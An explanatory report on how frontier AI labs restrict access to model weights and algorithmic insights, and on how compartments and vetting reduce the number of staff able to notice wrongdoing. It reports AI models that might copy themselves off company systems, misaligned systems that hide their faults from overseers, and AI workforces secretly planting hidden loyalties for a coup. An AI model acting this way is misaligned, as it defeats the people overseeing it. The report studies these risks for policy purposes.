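# Small Cleared Teams or Many Inside Observers: Security and Internal Oversight at Frontier AI Labs

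## Access, vetting and inside observers at frontier AI labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Because these systems are valuable and perhaps dangerous, many security specialists want fewer and better-vetted people to have access to them. Critics worry that this would leave fewer people able to notice when a lab hides a bad test result or breaks a promise about safety, since its staff are often the only ones in a position to do so. The dispute is hard to follow because both sides use "access", "staff" and "insiders" loosely.

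### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab mainly has to guard its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the files that hold them can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and they are much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research institute RAND, point out that an insight is usually spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads rather than held in a single file. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on.

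The weights of a large model take up so much space that a company can make copying them slow and conspicuous by capping the rate at which data leaves its network. Such a cap does not stop a researcher from explaining a training technique in conversation.

The possible thieves range from amateurs to foreign intelligence services. RAND grades protection against them from SL1 to SL5 for weights, and a matching scale (ISL1 to ISL5) covers insights. No company claims to keep everyone out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, described a level of protection called ASL-3, meant to stop activists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and states that hack indiscriminately. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with the backing or resources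 of a state. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is enough against cybercrime syndicates and insiders but too little against a determined government. It also counts the AI itself as a threat, since a model running on company systems might try to copy itself elsewhere.

Companies meet these threats partly by vetting people and partly by limiting what each person may see. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct, both before they get access and while they have it, and any employer can do some of it. Only a government can give a clearance, which is a formal decision that a person may see secret information. In the United States, the decision follows a background investigation, and even then the holder may read a particular secret only if they need to know it. A lab's weights are company property, so unless a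 government classifies them, a clearance does not itself determine who can access them. A "cleared team" at an AI lab is therefore a team whose members hold clearances or have passed an equivalent check.

A compartment is a body of information closed to everyone except named people who need it for their work. Suppose a lab finds a cheaper way to train its models, and one part of the method concerns data and another the training run. If separate teams know the separate parts, a spy who recruits a member of one team gets half the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting insights. Under this principle, a lab keeps the complete insight in as few places as possible, admits only people who need to know it, and separates areas more strictly as the expected attacker gets stronger. At the top of their scale the separation is physical,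 with isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take government support and years of preparation.

An inside observer is a staff member who can see enough of a lab's conduct to recognise danger or wrongdoing. Much of that conduct happens before customers use a product. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the kinds of model that companies run in-house: versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing; versions that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour; and versions tuned for hacking, some of which go to vetted outside defenders. The essay argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run inside companies with little or no outside scrutiny, and that a company may never evaluate some of them.

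An outsider can test what a company releases and read what it publishes. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, for instance, lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the first, which warns that the company's models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An investor learns from this that such things happened, but an engineer who worked on the model may know which test went wrong, who heard about it and what the company did next. That engineer can object in a meeting or ask for a second test while there is still time. The engineer can also tell a board member or a regulator which record to ask for, which matters because even a regulator with full legal power to demand documents has to know that a document exists.

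Inside observers who know about a problem may not report it, because they could lose their jobs and often a good deal of money. Anthropic's outstanding stock options alone had a paper value of about $98 billion at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The number of inside observers is therefore only an upper limit on how many will raise an alarm.

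### Staff, access lists and observers

People arguing about lab security tend to confuse three numbers. The first is total staff, which counts everyone the company employs. The second is the number of people authorised to reach a given asset. Each asset has its own access list, so the people who can copy one model's weights may have no rights over another's. The third is the number of inside observers, the people who know enough to recognise a given wrongdoing, and it varies from one wrongdoing to another.

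The people who can copy a lab's model weights may be mostly different from the people who could tell that the lab was about to break a safety promise. Suppose an invented lab, Marram, has 2,000 staff, of whom 60 engineers can copy or move the weights of its newest model. Marram has promised not to release a model that fails a certain safety test. If its managers were tempted to release one anyway, about 300 people would be able to tell, including the testers, the researchers who read the test reports, some lawyers and the people who run the release. Only a few of the 60 engineers are among them, since an engineer can look after the storage system for years without opening a test report.

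| What Marram does | Total staff | Access list for the weights | Inside observers of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 60 | 300 |
| Hires 1,500 salespeople and support staff | 3,500 | 60 | 300 |
| Lays off 500 people who never saw test reports | 1,500 | 60 | 300 |
| Moves the weights to a locked system and lets researchers use the model through an interface | 2,000 | 15 | 300 |
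| Stops sending test reports to anyone outside the testing team | 2,000 | 60 | 40 |

Locking up the weights makes them much harder to steal from Marram, and all 300 people can still read the reports. Restricting the reports does nothing to protect the weights, since the same 60 engineers can still copy them, and it removes 260 of the people who could have noticed a broken promise. A critic worried about reduced access therefore has reason to object to the restricted reports rather than the locked system, and a security chief can't justify restricting the reports as protection for the weights.

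Real companies are messier than Marram. Their access lists can include people who are not staff. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access the company had given a contractor, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. Staff can also lack access. When Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, it told some of those affected that they would stay employed until 21 November but lose their internal access at once, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*.

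Algorithmic insights are a more serious complication. Weights are a file, and a person can know everything about a lab's conduct without being able to copy it. An insight is knowledge, so restricting access to it means limiting who knows it, and the documents and conversations that contain it are often the same ones that would show an observer what the company is doing. A researcher whom Marram shuts out of a training project doesn't learn the training method, and probably also loses the chance to hear that the project's last model did something alarming. The overlap is only partial, because someone can learn that a test failed without learning how the lab trained the model, if the company takes care to record the two separately.

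### Are the labs shrinking?

Anthropic's staff has grown while AI has taken over much of its coding, although one version of the worry about oversight assumes that lab staffs are shrinking as AI takes over the work. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, IBTimes UK reports from the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same figure on page 228 of the filing. Headcount rose by about 170% in the final year of that period, which implies a staff of roughly 2,000 in September 2025. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

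OpenAI has also been hiring. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters relayed the report in a story carried by The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, but could not immediately confirm the plan. The longer trend is clearly upward. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 770 people at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023.

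The roles new hires fill matter as much as their number. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* mentions product development, engineering, research and sales, as well as specialists who help business customers use OpenAI's tools. A researcher may well become an inside observer, but a consultant who spends the week at a customer's office probably will not. In terms of the table above, much of this growth may look like Marram hiring salespeople.

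Meta is the best evidence for the premise. Reporter.gr says its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 people after the layoffs of October 2025. The layoffs affected infrastructure, product work and the older research group FAIR, but spared TBD Lab, the small group that holds many of the company's most expensive recruits. The 3,000 figure is now a year old, and the unit has probably changed a good deal since. Chandler (2026) reports in *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*, an article in a minor outlet, that Meta laid off 8,000 employees and moved 7,000 others to AI work, which would mean a smaller company with more people on AI.

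*Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a further plan for much deeper cuts, based on internal documents that Reuters reviewed. "Project OT" would have cut parts of the workforce by as much as 60%, with AI agents running the workflows under minimal human oversight and smaller, "talent-dense" teams managing the agents. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta then cancelled the second wave of layoffs because the agents had underdelivered. This is decent evidence that at least one large AI developer wanted to run parts of itself with far fewer people, but poor evidence that any of them can do so yet. The obstacle was the quality of the agents, which may improve.

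There is less evidence on Google DeepMind and xAI, and recent news about both concerns departures. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that in August 2026 Hassabis handed the running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Jeff Dean left Google with three senior colleagues to found a company. It adds that Google had lost top AI employees to Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that xAI, now the AI group of Elon Musk's SpaceX, cut about 60 people who worked on the video and image tool Grok Imagine in a single week. Neither report gives a total headcount, so they don't show whether either lab as a whole has grown or shrunk.

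The premise is false for the two companies with the best figures, half true for Meta, and unsettled for the other two. A weaker version does hold up. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint, and each engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue and lines of code are crude measures of how much work needs oversight. Still, a company that does several times more business per employee, much of it through software agents, has fewer people watching each piece of work even as its staff grows.

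### How labs limit access today

OpenAI has made the most visible change. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a system of "information tenting" at the company. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, staff join a sensitive project only when the company formally "reads them in", a phrase from secret government programmes, and only they may open the project's material or discuss it. The rule separates even senior staff from one another by project. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI restricted where staff may discuss sensitive matters such as new algorithms, put fingerprint locks around its offices, and cut its computers off from the internet except for approved connections. City AM also reports that OpenAI moved sensitive projects, including o1 (codenamed Strawberry),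 to isolated, offline systems.

A tent is, in this report's terms, a compartment meant mainly to protect insights. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the measures were not a response to any specific breach. Press accounts connected them with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025 and that OpenAI accused of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Tents would do little to prevent distillation, which requires only the answers the product gives its users. They make more sense against spies, or against the recruiting campaign Meta was running at the time, reportedly offering some OpenAI developers nine-figure signing bonuses, because a researcher who had access to only one tent can take only that project's secrets to a new employer.

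From the start, the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM. The paper also noted growing concern about xenophobia in how high-trust jobs are filled, since a large share of Silicon Valley's technical talent is of Asian descent. None of this coverage discussed how tenting affects the staff's ability to notice wrongdoing.

When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for its model weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under a two-person rule, nobody can access the weights without a second authorised person's approval. Binary allowlisting restricts staff computers to programs on an approved list. Anthropic's accompanying report also includes limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make a huge file hard to smuggle out. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company's February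 2026 risk report still listed the bandwidth limits and the allowlisting, although the bandwidth limits worked at the network level and RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits.

These controls have little effect on what else the company's employees know. A two-person rule prevents anyone on the access list from acting alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague, but it need not shorten the list. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy explicitly distinguished insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights from other insiders. Employees without that access can still read safety test results if the company circulates them, but the rules on weights do not determine whether it does.

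OpenAI is the clearest case of staff growing while access narrows. It already had tents in place when it planned to add 3,500 people by the end of 2026. The press accounts do not give the size of any tent, and the critics' case depends heavily on whether a typical one holds twenty people or several hundred. Hiring salespeople does not increase the number of inside observers, and that number falls each time a researcher is no longer allowed to hear about a neighboring project.

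## The case for small, vetted teams

The case for OpenAI's tents rests on the risk of espionage. A researcher who understands a training technique can take it to a rival or a foreign government in her head, and guards and network filters can't stop her. An intelligence service that wants the technique needs only one willing, careless or frightened person among those who know it. Cutting that group from 300 people to 15 gives the service far fewer people to search for debts, grudges and relatives it can threaten, and it lets the company vet each member properly.

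### One recruit is enough

For their report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. They list 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six, most of which concern what people say, display or remember. One is elicitation, or drawing a secret out of someone in conversation.

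The participants worried most about human intelligence, the craft of getting secrets out of people. Its methods include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing an agent among a company's job applicants. They also worried about employees accidentally revealing secrets at conferences. Some routes, such as tricking staff or exploiting former employees, looked feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because they depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The most capable attacker on the scale is a state that puts 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation over several years.

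A technique is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows it independently has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is then 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*, or 78% for 300 people and 7% for 15. Dividing the technique among teams can work as well as telling fewer people. If three teams of 100 each know a different third, a thief needs a leak from every team. The chance of that is about 6%, even though all 300 people still work there and know part of the technique.

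Real colleagues are not independent in this way, and a determined intelligence service would target all three teams at once, so the gain from dividing a secret is probably smaller. Still, the example explains why security specialists care more about the number of people with complete knowledge than about total headcount.

A stolen technique can also be worth more than a stolen model, because the weights give a thief one finished system, while a technique improves every system the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who acquires several years of such improvements can therefore make up for a lot of missing hardware. Someone without chips, data and engineers could make little use of the technique, but could still sell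 it to a government that has them.

### Fewer people who can reach the weights

The argument applies most easily to model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government information-security specialists, but only two specialized in insider threats. The group disagreed widely about exotic attacks, such as reading secrets from a machine's stray signals, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

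Most people who work with a model never need to read the file that holds it, so a lab can let them use the model through an interface, as Marram did with its locked system. Fewer people then have access to the file, and the lab doesn't have to cut staff. Of the measures security specialists propose, this one should trouble critics least.

Restricting access to a small team works less well for protecting insights. A model's architecture, the design that its weights fit into, is small enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND put it in 2024. Many more people need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run efficiently. Partly for that reason, RAND left architecture out of the 2024 report. The 2026 report addresses the harder problem of protecting it.

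### Dividing what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each of their five levels to a type of attacker. ISL1 should stop amateurs, ISL2 lone professionals looking for an easy target, and ISL3 criminal gangs and insiders. ISL4 is for the routine operations of leading states and ISL5 for their top-priority operations. Each level includes everything below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require but not which insights deserve it, and they accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

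An invented company, FrontierOrg, illustrates the levels. Its training team has found a recipe that produces a model of a given ability with far less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no controls, Chen asks a colleague for the recipe on the company's chat system. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A spy needs to trick only one of those people to get an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and FrontierOrg has no record of who has a copy.

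ISL1 adds ordinary security measures such as encrypted messages and stronger logins. Chen opens the training team's files herself and reads the full recipe. Outsiders have a harder time getting in, but a login stolen from any employee still gives access to everything.

At ISL2, FrontierOrg asks its staff to share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen no longer has access to the training team's files, so she goes through her manager, and the head of the training team sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The arrangement depends on managers' judgment and staff habits rather than a formal barrier between the teams, and the authors expect it to cost little.

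ISL3 formalizes this habit. FrontierOrg gives the two teams' compartments code names, ALPINE and SUMMIT, keeps a list of who may enter each, and has members sign confidentiality agreements specific to their compartment. A member of ALPINE writes Chen a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The system also raises an alert because this is the first exchange between the two compartments. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to collect pieces from many teams without leaving a conspicuous trail. The company also screens new hires for sensitive roles and uses software that flags unusual behaviour on its systems.

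ISL4 adds a two-person rule for the most sensitive insights, so two authorised members of ALPINE must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. A planted spy gets the contents of one compartment at most. ISL4 also requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure and to get approval for foreign travel.

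By ISL5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to administrators who are cleared to route it but not to read technical material. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand on a storage device to a meeting point. People in the top compartments work in only one of them, and moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. They hold a government clearance or have passed an equivalent check, they cannot work on insights from home, and FrontierOrg may require them to live on or beside the site. A foreign state that wants a second compartment's secrets has to run a second operation against different people in a different building.

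Chen gets roughly the same answer at every level from ISL2 up. The company protects the recipe, and she can still do her job, though more slowly. But the example favours compartments, because Chen knows exactly what to ask and the answer is narrow. Someone in SUMMIT with a vague worry that ALPINE's last training run had produced something dangerous would have no precise question to submit and, at ISL5, nobody to raise the worry with informally.

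### Vetting the whole staff

The fullest scheme for deciding who may join a small team comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March. The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for developing their successors than for serving customers. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

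The draft assigns every position in a company to one of five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings its holder to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Tier | Vetting | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form, with fresh checks every 18 months at SenL-1 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
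| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and with referees | Also the two-person rule and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4, with fresh checks every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form copies the one the American government uses for security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. The draft would vet every employee this way, even a salesperson at the lowest tier, but give only a few the most sensitive access.

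The draft does not settle how few people could work on a protected model. Staff may use the protected network only inside hardened areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules require every researcher who works on a protected model to either hold the top clearance or be escorted. A lab could respond by vetting hundreds of researchers to the top tier, which would keep its teams large, or by letting only a handful in. The exact tier definitions are in a separate framework document.

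Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet well enough. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearance, and their first open question is whether labs will need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws to make it adequate. They are also unsure how to check citizens of other countries to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws would allow.

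The American government has begun to offer some of that help. In June 2026, Just Security reports, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with any AI company that wants help protecting its most advanced models. The memorandum suggested help with vetting staff, among other things. Officials had earlier suggested a cruder way to shorten access lists, by barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether. Objections from the industry kept that idea out of an executive order the same month. ISL5 comes fairly close to such a ban, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine certain insights to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff.

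Nevo argues for a larger government role in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He argues that companies left alone will underinvest in security because they suffer only part of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with their systems, and because a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that don't. Nevo also co-wrote both RAND reports, so the agreement among the three texts is not independent confirmation.

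He would have two federal agencies design background checks for staff with access to sensitive systems. Employment law might need exceptions to allow this, and he points to nuclear power regulation as a precedent. The government would also spend tens of billions of dollars on extremely secure data centres and admit only the vetted people needed to run them. Official teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an employee's login to see how much a rogue insider could do.

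In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called on the country to lock down its AI labs. Nevo is more cautious. He wants the government to develop the tools now so that labs can tighten security quickly if their models become critical to national security, but he leaves open whether a lab should adopt all of them at once. He and the task force both stress that some preparations take years. Constructing a shielded building or vetting several hundred people takes longer than rewriting access rules, which a company can do in a week.

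### The costs they count

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be a small burden, ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company works. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, which is difficult if each person may enter only one compartment. The experts consulted for the paper argued most over measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified so much disruption.

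RAND's summary of what a lab gives up at higher security levels covers the speed and freedom of its work, but leaves out how many people could still notice if managers hid a dangerous result. RAND's ISL2 measures do include reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers, but RAND classes them as defence against insider threats.

Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between security and speed, and asks for staff screening that takes account of "hiring efficiency". He does not expect merely preparing the tools to slow work down. Thiergart and colleagues worry that their limits on moving weights between sites could prevent training one model across several distant data centres. Their open questions on personnel cover whether vetting is adequate, foreign staff and privacy law, but not who would notice misconduct inside a Red Zone.

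The omission probably has something to do with who took part. RAND's 2026 participants included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in attacks through human intelligence, but only one expert in AI safety and one in AI research. Security professionals tend to see the company as the thing to protect and the employee as a possible threat. RAND's scale of attackers puts a disgruntled employee in the same category as a criminal hacking group. That is reasonable from a security team's point of view, because either could steal the same files.

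It can also mislead a security team about people who object. The task force's draft reproduces federal guidance that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers", and the draft lets a company suspend an employee's access when such warning signs appear. A researcher who had spent three months arguing that a model was unsafe to release would show much the same signs. The guidance tells companies to involve lawyers to protect employees' privacy, which is sensible but would not help her keep her access.

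The draft may also slow down some safety work. Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights. Staff would do this work in the most restricted part of the network, where every program would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it ran. They could not write and run code interactively. The rule is a sensible defense against a thief smuggling in a copying tool, but it would hamper researchers following up a strange result, who usually need to run dozens of small experiments in an afternoon.

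Some of the proposed controls add watchers. At ISL4, RAND would require people in powerful technical roles to take leave and rotate their duties, so that someone else does the job for a while and may spot misuse. The two-person rule puts a witness beside anyone who handles the most sensitive material, and the records of transfers between compartments would help an investigator later. These controls make it harder for one employee to misbehave unseen, but they do much less about a decision that senior managers take together, because the managers' own security team reads the alerts.

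Preventing theft also protects oversight. This gives advocates a good answer to critics who fear that small teams would weaken it, although the advocates don't put it in those terms. RAND pointed out in 2024 that whoever steals a model's weights can run it without restrictions or monitoring, and that at least one leading model had already leaked irreversibly. The original lab's employees can't see what a thief does with the copy or object to it internally. Even a lab with 300 alert researchers could lose all the benefit of their vigilance overnight if its weights were badly guarded.

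That answer is convincing for weights, which a lab can lock up while its researchers go on reading test reports. It is less convincing when the lab closes off the research itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as one example, a compartment for innovations that apply specifically to potentially dangerous capabilities. Foreign spies would badly want to get into that compartment, and colleagues on other projects would have more reason to ask about its work than about any other work in the lab.

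## The case for many inside observers

In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI labs published an open letter called "Right to Warn". They claimed that as long as governments do not effectively oversee these companies, their employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. This claim would be weaker if government inspectors worked inside the labs. It also assumes that employees can see enough to notice problems, but those outside a compartment cannot see the work inside it.

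In July 2026, staff at many labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about what they were seeing. A letter signed by people at different companies is hard to dismiss as one employee's grudge. But signatories can describe only what their employers let them see, so the public will learn less from such letters as access narrows.

Staff matter most as observers of AI systems that a lab uses itself and never sells. Customers never see these systems, so only employees can report strange behaviour unless the lab invites outsiders in. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, devoted its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* to such systems. The report warns that a lab could put a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, to work on AI research and lose control of it. It also warns that a few people could gather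 power inside a company without anyone noticing or restraining them.

### What a secret project would look like

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these two worries in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he sees a good chance that somebody will train one before the decade ends.

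He predicts that, by default, the company that does so will keep it secret for some months. Only a few teams in a closed-off group, the leadership and the security staff will know what the newest systems can do. He guessed that the public usually heard of a capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expects leaders to stretch that delay. Companies are tightening their internal barriers anyway. AGI can do much of the research itself, so a secret project will need fewer people than Google's Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) or Maven (software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon). Leaders will also want secrecy because publicity could provoke a backlash, spur competitors or get the project shut down. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding.

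A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest AIs were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo gives examples of the questions these people would have to settle. Should the AI always obey its owners, or should it refuse and alert the public if they become corrupt? If it behaves well, is it trustworthy or pretending? Should the company undertake a slow redesign that would weaken the system but might make its thinking easier to read?

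He expects the White House to be in the group even if the company's leaders have bad motives. If they don't tell the president what is going on and an employee does, the president may get scared and shut the project down. If they have already briefed him and asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, he will see the employee as a traitor. Briefing the president therefore removes the most powerful person inside observers could turn to.

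Kokotajlo argues that some faults in an AI's goals are easy to find, while others lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce a few of the second kind, and even one could be catastrophic once AI systems outperform humans and hold wide permissions. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is sound, perhaps because they would rather not think they had been reckless. He also counts a system as misaligned if it does exactly what its makers want but the makers are selfish or careless about risk. A small group is badly placed to notice its own selfishness or carelessness.

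His other conclusion holds even if the system works as intended. A tiny group would control it, and could instruct it to help them take over the government. They might be tempted to commit lesser abuses first. If they feared a trial for reckless decisions they had already made, for instance, they could ask their AIs how to avoid one.

Events since April 2025 match some of these steps. OpenAI's tents, which the Financial Times described three months later, are the kind of barrier he predicted, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers labs government help with security. Other events count against the forecast. Anthropic has kept hiring, and although it limited who could use Mythos Preview, it announced the model publicly, probably because investors and customers reward such announcements. The forecast could still be right, because a company with true AGI might behave differently,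 but it rests on a guess about motives.

### What he would open, and what his readers answered

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would speed up an international race. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He still wants to keep model weights from terrorists, so he does not object to securing them.

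He wants companies to publish the capabilities of their best internal systems once those systems pass set benchmarks. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. Each company would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without clearing their posts first. He says he is less sure of these policies than of the argument behind them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends an even more open arrangement, in which academics and the public could see the evidence that lab insiders now keep to themselves.

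Most of this concerns outsiders, and only the rule on employees' posts concerns inside observers directly. After *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that published scores, model access and candid employees would help other American companies and open-source developers catch up. They would learn which research directions work, attract investors more easily and train their own models on the published model's answers. Another reader replied that the real question is whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety, and whether that gain outweighs the benefit of informing people outside the industry. Neither could say how large the speed-up would be. The objection about helping competitors applies much less to telling another 200 of the company's own staff, although staff do change employers.

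The same reader worried about misuse by ten thousand outsiders, then partly withdrew the concern after others suggested monitoring. If each researcher made few enough requests, AI tools and human auditors could check a sample of the transcripts.

One reader replied, more basically, that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, and that no one has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into a set of goals. Publicity might therefore only change which small group is in charge, most likely by handing control to the president. This is a serious answer to Kokotajlo's second conclusion but doesn't affect the first, since a wider audience could still find a technical fault. The reader conceded that in a group containing both idealists and ruthless people, each ruthless person would have to pretend to care about the public, or the idealists would unite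 against them. That pretence might end up shaping the AI's goals. If so, the mix of people matters even in a small group.

Others doubted that there would be much to hide. One reader wrote that anyone following AI can list the problems left to solve, such as longer tasks and better memory, so a company nine months ahead has probably solved those. A defender of the essay accepted that people in the industry and their investors roughly know what is happening, but said that without credible sources the public can dismiss it as hype. On this view, employees mainly contribute credibility, because a researcher who saw the test can confirm what outsiders had only guessed.

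A reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter questioned the step about the White House. If officials might threaten a lab that does not give them the access they want, its leaders could reasonably prefer to hide the project and risk discovery. Employees would also hesitate to report to the government for the same reason. The president would then be unaware of the project rather than part of a conspiracy, but an employee with a warning would not be much better off.

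The comparison with the Manhattan Project also raises a problem for people who want many observers. A LessWrong reader pointed out that some of the scientists who passed its secrets to Moscow wanted to prevent one country from dictating to the rest, which telling Congress could not have achieved. The same kind of political conscience might lead someone to report a dangerous experiment, so a lab that recruits people with strong convictions and shows them a great deal could get spies as well as whistleblowers.

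### Fewer people who could talk

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the fullest account of how a few people might take power with AI. It begins with how people seized power in the past. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people may refuse to help, which gives them some bargaining power, and they may also tell others what is happening.

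Whistleblowing is a powerful check on large secret projects. Building a private army would take many people and a long time, so someone would notice and stop it well before it could challenge the state. Forethought expects AI to remove this obstacle, because AI systems could design weapons without human researchers who might blow the whistle, and robots could later make them without human factory workers.

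The same thing could happen inside a lab. As of 2025, secretly altering a prominent model to serve one person (a hidden loyalty) would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. But a chief executive with a workforce of AI systems capable of doing research could order them to do it.

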